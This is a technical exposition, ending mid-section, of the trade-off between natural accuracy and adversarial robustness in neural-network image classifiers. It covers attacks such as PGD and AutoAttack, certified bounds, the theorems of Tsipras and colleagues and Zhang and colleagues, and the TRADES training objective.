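# The Trade-off Between Natural Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks

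## Natural risk, adversarial risk and how each is measured

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of new test inputs that it labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is a stricter measure, which requires the label to stay correct even after someone has made a small change to the input to cause an error. Networks with excellent accuracy can have almost no robustness, and training a network to be robust tends to lower its accuracy on unchanged inputs. Much of the research on this trade-off asks whether the data make that loss unavoidable or whether better training could prevent it.

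An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where two labels tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is a point that lies very near a correctly classified input but on the wrong side of the boundary.

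Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the pixel values in a picture of a panda up or down by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The eye cannot see the difference. According to the caption in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, labelled the altered copy a gibbon.

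The changes are effective because of their direction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. Moving each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, so an ε too small to see can shift the sum a lot when n is in the thousands. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by .25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. Their wider claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, is a hypothesis, though the success of an attack that takes so little computation supports it.

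### Two risks and a budget

Write f for the classifier, X for a random input and Y for its true label. The natural risk is the probability of an error on the input as it comes:

R_nat(f) = Pr[ f(X) ≠ Y ]

The adversarial risk is the probability that an error lies within reach:

R_adv(f) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε ]

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change. Natural accuracy is one minus the natural risk, and robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the two risks natural and robust error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, while Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call the two accuracies standard and adversarial accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The gap between the two risks, called the boundary error, is the probability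 that f labels the input correctly but mislabels some point within ε of it.

Most research measures the size of a change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than the budget. Image files commonly store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows every red, green and blue value to rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

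The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker may shift a single colour value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a small image and shift each by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on its public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it set an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

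The adversarial risk compares the classifier's label for x′ with the true label of X, which makes sense only if the perturbation does not change the true label. A budget that is too large can break this assumption. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey, so that no classifier can tell the images apart. Even a sensible budget captures only one kind of similarity, since slightly rotating a picture can change many pixels by a lot. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small changes in these norms as necessary but not sufficient.

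### How an attack searches

Natural risk is easy to estimate by running the classifier on a few thousand fresh inputs and counting the errors. Adversarial risk is much harder to estimate because every input has a continuum of neighbours that the classifier could misclassify. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and no efficient general method is known, so researchers search for errors among the neighbours instead.

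A tiny change to an input or to the network's weights almost never changes the number of errors, so the error count gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow. Attacks and training therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count. The most common is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. It is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

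Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues popularised, drives this loss up in small steps. (The name comes from minimisation, but here the method climbs.) Against an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box of images that differ from the original by at most ε in every number.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
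3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the harmful direction.
4. If a number has left the box, return it to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the label.

The attack on GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method, is a relative of PGD that starts from the original image and uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

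The same search drives adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, for each batch of images, the programmer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each within a budget of eight levels, so every update needed seven extra gradient computations.

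### Bounds from below and from above

PGD can show that a classifier errs on an input within the perturbation budget, but failing to find an error does not prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it. The share of test inputs on which the classifier errs under attack is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial risk over the test set, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The difference can be several points. One adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD but 45.8% under twenty, because the more thorough search found more errors.

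A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within the budget, and such proofs give an upper bound on adversarial risk. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a certificate as a rigorous lower bound on the distance at which the label first changes. Deep networks have no simple exact formula for this distance, but for a linear classifier with two labels, the distance in the ℓ∞ norm is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

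Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe a simple substitute, interval bound propagation. It takes the lowest and highest value that each pixel may have and carries both through the network layer by layer to get a box that contains every possible output. If the lowest possible score of the true label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the input is certified as safe. But the box also contains outputs that no permitted image produces, so some safe inputs fail the test. The share of inputs that fail is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial risk, and often a loose one. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound and often reduces natural accuracy further.

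The upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk are sometimes close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a network that had been trained for certification on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and the attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its adversarial risk on those test images is between 6.04% and 6.68%. For CIFAR-10 at larger budgets, certified networks were far less competitive, and most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks alone.

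The measurement therefore depends on the quality of the attack, because a failed search can only make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, p rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the search has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is close. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack that increased the cross-entropy, but other attacks showed that the true figure was at most 40.22%.

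Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings nobody has to choose:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy;
- the same method with a different loss, a ratio of score differences that stays the same if one multiplies all the scores by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

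An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 published networks with no random component and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

AutoAttack became the standard test because it gave strong results with moderate computation and no tuning, which made figures from different laboratories comparable. Croce and colleagues adopted it for RobustBench, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool there. The error rate it measures is still a lower bound on adversarial risk. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers and some other designs on which standard attacks are unreliable, and it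 invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. Results also depend on the software used to run an attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how closely they matched the best known result on each network, and the self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

### Three claims about the trade-off

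The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible natural risk, so it provides the baseline for measuring lost accuracy. It assigns each input its most probable label. Its risk need not be zero, since identical inputs can carry different labels. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising a well-chosen surrogate loss leads to the same labels as the Bayes classifier. But the Bayes classifier is defined separately for each input, so its decision boundary can lie close to the data. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which the Bayes classifier is highly accurate but cannot be robust.

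The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached a natural accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network made about eight more errors per hundred unchanged images, but it correctly labelled nearly half of the images under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 later networks and found that such a loss of natural accuracy is typical.

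Discussions of this pattern often run together three claims that need quite different support.

Adversarial risk is never below natural risk, whatever the classifier, distribution or budget. The budget always includes the unchanged input, so any error on that input also counts as an adversarial error. This inequality is not evidence of a trade-off, because it relates two risks of the same classifier and a trade-off can only be shown by comparing different classifiers. A single classifier could still have the lowest possible risk of both kinds.

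For some distributions, no classifier can minimize both natural and adversarial risk. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the Bayes classifier has a natural risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of 1, while a classifier that gives every input the same label achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1/2. More data or a better algorithm would not remove this conflict. Other distributions have no such conflict. If every input has one true label and inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can achieve zero risk of both kinds by giving every point within ε of an input that input's label.

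*Present training methods lose natural accuracy.* This is an empirical regularity with exceptions. Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the natural risk of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84% by training it partly on one-step adversarial examples. When a loss does occur, the cause may be the data, the network or the training algorithm. Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, and some returned the same label for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Larger networks trained on the same images against the same attack did learn to classify, so the collapse came from the small networks' limited capacity. A measured drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that no classifier could be both accurate and robust on the same data.

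## An example in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Proving that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on some data requires knowing exactly how the data are generated, and nobody knows that for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues therefore invented a distribution simple enough to analyse by hand, in a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. Zhao still uses a version of it to illustrate the trade-off.

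The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} each come independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and variance 1.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The feature x₁ is strong because it gives 95% accuracy on its own. Each of the other features is weak, because its distributions under the two labels are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.03 and −0.03. These overlap almost completely, so the feature's sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, which is too small to turn a +1 into a −1 in the strong feature and much smaller than the random spread of the weak ones.

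### What averaging gains and a small shift destroys

The weak features predict the label well when averaged. Their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000, or 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero, which happens 0.13% of the time. A classifier that returns the sign of this average therefore has a natural accuracy of 99.87% without using the strong feature.

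An attacker who subtracts 0.06y from every weak feature moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y without changing its spread, so the classifier is wrong 99.87% of the time. Half that budget would be enough to reduce it to guessing. As in the panda example, the attack works because thousands of tiny coordinated changes add up.

The Bayes classifier, which weighs all the evidence correctly, is also vulnerable to the shift that defeats averaging. It returns the sign of 0.06 times the sum of the weak features plus 2.94 times the strong one, where 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. Its natural accuracy is about 99.95%, but the shift reduces this to about 0.6%, because the weak features' part of the score typically has a magnitude of around 18 and the strong feature can rarely change the outcome.

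### Why no other classifier escapes

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues extends this to every classifier. If the natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η the robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

The proof needs only two error rates. For any classifier, let a be its error rate on unperturbed inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is right. Strong features are wrong with probability 1 − p, so

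natural risk = (1 − p)a + pb ≤ δ.

The attacker subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves the strong feature alone. An input with label +1 and strong feature +1 then has weak features with mean −η, so it has the same distribution as a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore returns +1 equally often on both kinds of input. Since +1 is correct for the shifted inputs and wrong for the clean ones, the classifier's accuracy on these shifted inputs equals its error rate on the matching clean inputs. Averaged over the two labels, that rate is a.

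If the strong feature was wrong to begin with, the shifted input looks like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is right, and the classifier labels it correctly at rate b. Other perturbations within the budget may do even more damage, so

robust accuracy ≤ pa + (1 − p)b.

It remains to connect the two lines. Multiplying the first by p/(1 − p) gives

pa + p²b/(1 − p) ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

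Because p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least pa + (1 − p)b, which completes the proof.

With p = 0.95, the multiplier p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Each percentage point of natural accuracy above 95% lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 95% natural accuracy the bound is also 95%, and it is tight because the classifier that returns the strong feature reaches it.

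The proof assumes nothing about the form of the classifier, so it covers a neural network of any size as well as a linear rule. The same limit would hold with unlimited training data, because a and b both describe behaviour on the true distribution. The same shift also works against every classifier, which Tsipras and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

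Some later papers describe the result too narrowly. For example, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) presents it as a result "over all linear classifiers" and contrasts it with its own theorem for classifiers of any shape. The two theorems do not conflict. The later theorem bounds the distance between the robust decision boundary and the Bayes boundary, and it assumes that the data have continuous densities, so it does not cover this example, in which a feature has only two possible values.

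*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which robustness requires a classifier more complex than a linear one. Each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 1/2. Adding up the features gives almost perfect natural accuracy, but no linear classifier can bring its adversarial risk close to zero. A slightly more complex classifier can do so by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes every perturbation. Rounding does not help in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because a shifted weak feature takes values that are ordinary for the other class.

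### What each kind of training learns

Theorem 2.1 describes which combinations of natural and robust accuracy are possible, and Theorem 2.2 describes which one training produces for a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier with weights w that minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero only when the score w·x has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Theorem 2.2 applies when the weak features are slightly stronger than above, with η at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 features), the strong feature is right at most 97.5% of the time, and the weight vector has length 1.

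Under ordinary training, the weak features all get equal weight by symmetry, so they can be treated as a single combined feature, their sum divided by √d. At η = 4/√d, this feature has mean 4y and variance 1. A classifier that gave more weight to the strong feature than to the combined one would incur a noticeable loss whenever the strong feature was wrong, which is at least 2.5% of the time, and its average loss would exceed 0.0004. Putting all the weight on the combined feature gives a lower average loss than that. The combined feature therefore gets at least as much weight as the strong one, and its value is large enough to decide the label more than 99% of the time, so natural accuracy is above 99%. Shifting each weak feature by 2η against the label changes the combined feature's mean from 4y to −4y, so robust accuracy is below 1%.

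Under adversarial training, the best weight for a weak feature is zero. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with weight w adds ηw to that score on average, but the perturbation subtracts εw, which is at least twice as much. The classifier therefore uses only the strong feature, and its accuracy is p both on clean inputs and against any perturbation budget below 1. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by more than four points and raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95%.

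Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the same behaviour in a related model with two Gaussian classes, where the best linear classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations ignores features whose means are too small relative to the perturbation budget.

The calculation suggests a rule of thumb for linear classifiers, which is that a feature helps against an attacker only if its average product with the label is at least ε. Tsipras and colleagues checked this on MNIST, using only the handwritten 5s and 7s and a budget of 0.2. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, natural accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1% and robust accuracy rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. (For the test images the paper prints a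 natural accuracy of 70.05% and a robust accuracy of 74.65% after adversarial training. At least one of these must be a mistake, since robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy.)

They also tried to get robustness without adversarial training, by training a classifier in the ordinary way on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Past a certain point, adding pixels raised natural accuracy and lowered robustness, much as the theory predicts. The match is imperfect because some weak correlations in a finite training set are due to chance, and relying on them does not help on new images.

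### Robust and non-robust features

In a deep network the useful features are patterns spread over many pixels, so nobody can simply list them and check their correlations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that covers such patterns. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation of each input. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, and an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label.

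In the constructed distribution, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which drops to 0.84 under the worst shift of 0.06. The same shift takes a single weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the rescaled average of all the weak features from about 0.95 to −0.95. Without the shift, this average is more useful than the strong feature, and nothing in ordinary training discourages using it.

Tsipras and colleagues found some visual evidence that real networks differ in the same way. They mapped how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Large adversarial perturbations made against an adversarially trained network often turned the image into something a person would recognise as the other class. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which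 features a network needs, even though the images make sense to people.

Ilyas and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, tested the idea by changing the training data. In one experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the new image the original's label, so only features that the robust network used should still predict the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. They then used ordinary training on each set and tested the resulting networks on the unmodified test set, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the attack.

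| Training images | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can thus produce some robustness if the data contain the right features. But the network trained on the rebuilt images had lower natural accuracy than an adversarially trained network and less than a third of its robust accuracy, so the procedure separates the two kinds of feature only roughly.

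In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new target class. They perturbed the image slightly, within the same budget, so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and then replaced its original label with the new one. To a person, the images look mislabelled; a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog, for example. Yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

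That figure comes from random target classes, and the perturbations may have shifted some robust features slightly towards the new labels. A second version rules this out as the explanation by always moving each class to the next one in a fixed order. The visible features of a dog then consistently point to the wrong label, and a network that learned them would do worse on normal test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed order. These results are hard to explain unless adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

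Ilyas and colleagues also used the relabelled images to study how attacks transfer between networks. They trained five network designs on the images, and the designs that learned most from them were most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one set of weights. Non-robust features also do not always help on clean data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks outperform ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

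### What this leaves open for real images

The relabelling experiment shows that CIFAR-10 contains non-robust features and that networks can learn from them, but not that an accurate classifier needs them. In the constructed distribution, accuracy and robustness conflict because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect natural and robust accuracy, however useful the weak features were. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which training with any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

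The proof also needs a perturbation budget large enough to make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes both that image classes overlap in this way and that typical budgets are this large.

People seem to show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, since small pixel changes rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some image benchmarks, possibly because the networks use non-robust features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, a network that relies partly on non-robust features will lose the accuracy they provide when adversarial training makes them unusable. This second reply could well explain the losses seen in practice, but it applies to what present networks learn, and better training might still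 find robust features to replace the lost ones.

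## Alternating labels on a line and the bound that guides robust training

The conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' example depends on a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a simpler example in which every input has one true label and the conflict is still severe. The input X is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and its label switches between −1 and +1 every ε, which is also the attacker's budget. If ε is 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 have the label −1, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 have the label +1, and so on through ten intervals.

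The Bayes classifier follows this pattern and makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the opposite label, so an attacker can always cause an error, for example by moving 0.13 to 0.09. A classifier that always returns +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation can change its output.

| Classifier | Natural risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
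|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A pairing argument shows that no classifier escapes the conflict. Pair each input x from a −1 interval with x + ε, which lies in the next +1 interval, such as 0.03 with 0.13. The attacker can move either member of a pair onto the other. A classifier that labels both correctly makes no natural errors but two adversarial ones. If it gives both the same label, it makes one natural error and at least one adversarial error, and if it gets both wrong, it makes two of each. The natural and adversarial errors in a pair therefore always add up to at least two, and averaging over all pairs gives

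R_nat(f) + R_adv(f) ≥ 1.

Natural accuracy and robust accuracy thus cannot add up to more than 100%, so a classifier with 90% natural accuracy has at most 10% robust accuracy. Adversarial risk cannot be below 1/2, since it is never below natural risk. These limits depend on true labels changing within the budget, which may not happen in photographs.

### Natural risk plus boundary error

In both rows of the table, the first two numbers add up to the third. This holds for every classifier and every distribution, because each adversarial error is either an error on the unperturbed input or one that only a perturbation produces, and never both:

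R_adv(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f).

The trade-off in the example comes from the pairing argument, which uses the positions of the labels. This identity alone does not imply a trade-off, since it describes one classifier at a time. Removing enough of the line to leave gaps wider than 2ε between the intervals would eliminate the conflict, but the identity would still hold.

Zhang and colleagues studied data with no such gaps, where the coordinates of each input are independent and follow a bell curve or certain similar distributions. They proved that, for any classifier that returns each label half the time, the share of inputs within ε of the decision boundary is at least proportional to ε when ε is small, and that a flat boundary minimizes this share. If each coordinate follows a bell curve with variance 1/(2π), the minimum is about 2ε in any number of dimensions, so at least about 2% of inputs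 lie within 0.01 of the boundary. Each of these inputs counts as an adversarial error, because an attacker who can move it by 0.01 can make the classifier return either label.

### What a surrogate loss guarantees

To train on the two terms of the identity, Zhang and colleagues needed a smooth surrogate that is never smaller than the adversarial risk. For the natural term, they could use *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, in which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) had worked out when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the natural risk.

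From here on, let f(X) be a score whose sign gives the predicted label, +1 or −1, so Y·f(X) is positive when the classifier is right. A surrogate loss φ assigns a penalty φ(Y·f(X)) to each input, and R_φ(f) is the average penalty. For the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a).

Consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability q. A score s costs, on average,

q·φ(s) + (1 − q)·φ(−s).

The loss is *classification-calibrated* if, for every q except 1/2, the lowest expected loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. Without this property, training could minimize the loss and still produce the wrong label.

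With the hinge loss and q = 0.8, the average loss for a score s between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.6s. The best score is 1, which gives a loss of 0.4, and scores outside this range give a higher loss. If the score cannot be positive, the best score is 0, which gives a loss of 1. The wrong sign therefore adds at least 0.6 to the loss. It also adds 0.6 to the natural risk at this input, since the label −1 is wrong 80% of the time and the label +1 only 20%.

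The ψ-transform records this relation for every q. An input with q = (1 + t)/2 is one where the wrong label adds t to the natural risk, and ψ(t) is the least that the wrong sign adds to the surrogate loss there. (If the resulting curve is not convex, ψ is the largest convex function below it.) For the hinge loss, the lowest cost is 1 − t and the lowest cost with the wrong sign is 1, so ψ(t) = t. Because ψ is convex, the relation survives averaging over inputs:

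ψ( R_nat(f) − R*_nat ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

The stars mark the lowest values any function can reach, so R*_nat is the natural risk of the Bayes classifier. With the hinge loss, a classifier whose average loss is within 0.01 of the minimum is at most one percentage point less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

Other losses give weaker guarantees. For the exponential loss e^(−a), ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²), and the same 0.01 of excess loss allows up to 14 percentage points of excess risk. The logistic loss, the two-label form of the cross-entropy, allows up to about 12 points. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains that the best bound on excess risk that smoothly curved convex losses of this kind can give is proportional to the square root of the excess loss.

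A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that is not calibrated, a loss equal to e^(−2a) for negative scores a and e^(−a) for positive ones. This loss falls as the score increases, but it has a kink at zero. Its expected value is smallest at a score of 0 whether the label is +1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, so minimising it cannot determine which label is more likely.

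### An upper bound on adversarial risk

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues combines this guarantee with the identity. Let φ be calibrated and never negative, with φ(0) at least 1. For every distribution, every score function f and every λ > 0,

R_adv(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + R_bdy(f)

≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + average of [ max over X′ within ε of X of φ( f(X′)f(X)/λ ) ].

By the identity, the left side of the first inequality is the excess natural risk, R_nat(f) − R*_nat, plus the boundary error. The result of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the excess natural risk, and the boundary error stays as it is, which gives the inequality.

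The second inequality loosens the bound in two steps to replace the boundary error with a term that gradient descent can reduce. First, it counts every input whose predicted label can change within the budget, including those where the change would correct a mistake, whereas boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Second, it replaces this count with a loss. If X and X′ get different labels, the product f(X′)f(X) is negative and stays negative when divided by λ, so the loss is at least 1 (for a loss that never falls as its argument becomes more negative, which is true of all those in the paper). If the labels agree, the count is 0 and the loss is at least 0.

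The left side is the adversarial risk minus the lowest possible *natural* risk, R*_nat, which a classifier under attack may be unable to come close to. With alternating labels, R*_nat is 0 but every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2, so no training method could bring the left side below 1/2.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Theorem 3.2 shows that the upper bound is tight if the loss also tends to zero for large positive arguments. For any t between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left side equals t and the two sides of the inequality are arbitrarily close.

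The proof puts all inputs on two points where +1 is at least as likely as −1, and uses a classifier that returns −1 everywhere. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, +1 has probability 0.8 at both points, and f always returns the score −0.001. The natural risk is 0.8 and the Bayes classifier's is 0.2, so the left side of the bound is 0.6. The excess hinge loss is 0.6006. With λ = 0.000001, f(X′)f(X)/λ is 1, so the second term is zero and the right side is 0.6006.

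This classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its adversarial risk comes from mistakes on unperturbed inputs. The case shows that the natural part of the bound can be exact, but it does not test the part about perturbations. To test that part, consider the alternating labels and let the Bayes classifier return scores of +1 and −1. Its hinge loss is zero, the second term of the bound is 1 + 1/λ, and its adversarial risk is 1, so the bound is close when λ is large. On the same data, the classifier that always returns +1 has an average hinge loss of 1, so the bound is at least 1, which is at least twice the classifier's adversarial risk of 1/2.

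Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a real task, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 3s under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They trained with the hinge loss at four values of λ and found that the two sides of the bound differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. But robust accuracy was above 99.3% in every case, so the left side was only about 0.006, and the right side was roughly twice as large.

### The TRADES objective

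Since the bound holds for every classifier, making it small forces the adversarial risk to be small. This is the idea behind TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". For two labels, it minimises over f the average of

φ( f(X)Y ) + max over X′ within ε of X of φ( f(X)f(X′)/λ ).

The first term rewards correct labels on unperturbed inputs, and the second penalises predictions that change when the input is perturbed slightly. The objective omits the constant R*_φ because it does not depend on f. Zhang and colleagues also dropped ψ⁻¹ to keep the method simple, and λ roughly compensates for it. Dropping ψ⁻¹ makes no difference with the hinge loss, where ψ⁻¹(t) = t, but it does with the cross-entropy, where ψ⁻¹ rises steeply near zero.

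In the alternating-label example, λ determines whether training favors the robust classifier or the accurate one. With scores of +1 and −1 and hinge loss, the objective at λ = 1 is 2 for the Bayes classifier and 1 for the constant classifier, so minimizing it would select the constant classifier, which is more robust. At λ = 10, the values are 1.1 and 1.9, so minimizing it would select the Bayes classifier, which is more accurate.

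For more than two labels, the method has to leave the theorem further behind. A network then returns a list p(X) of probabilities, one per label, and the usual form of TRADES minimises the average of

−log p_Y(X) + β · max over X′ within ε of X of KL( p(X) ‖ p(X′) ).

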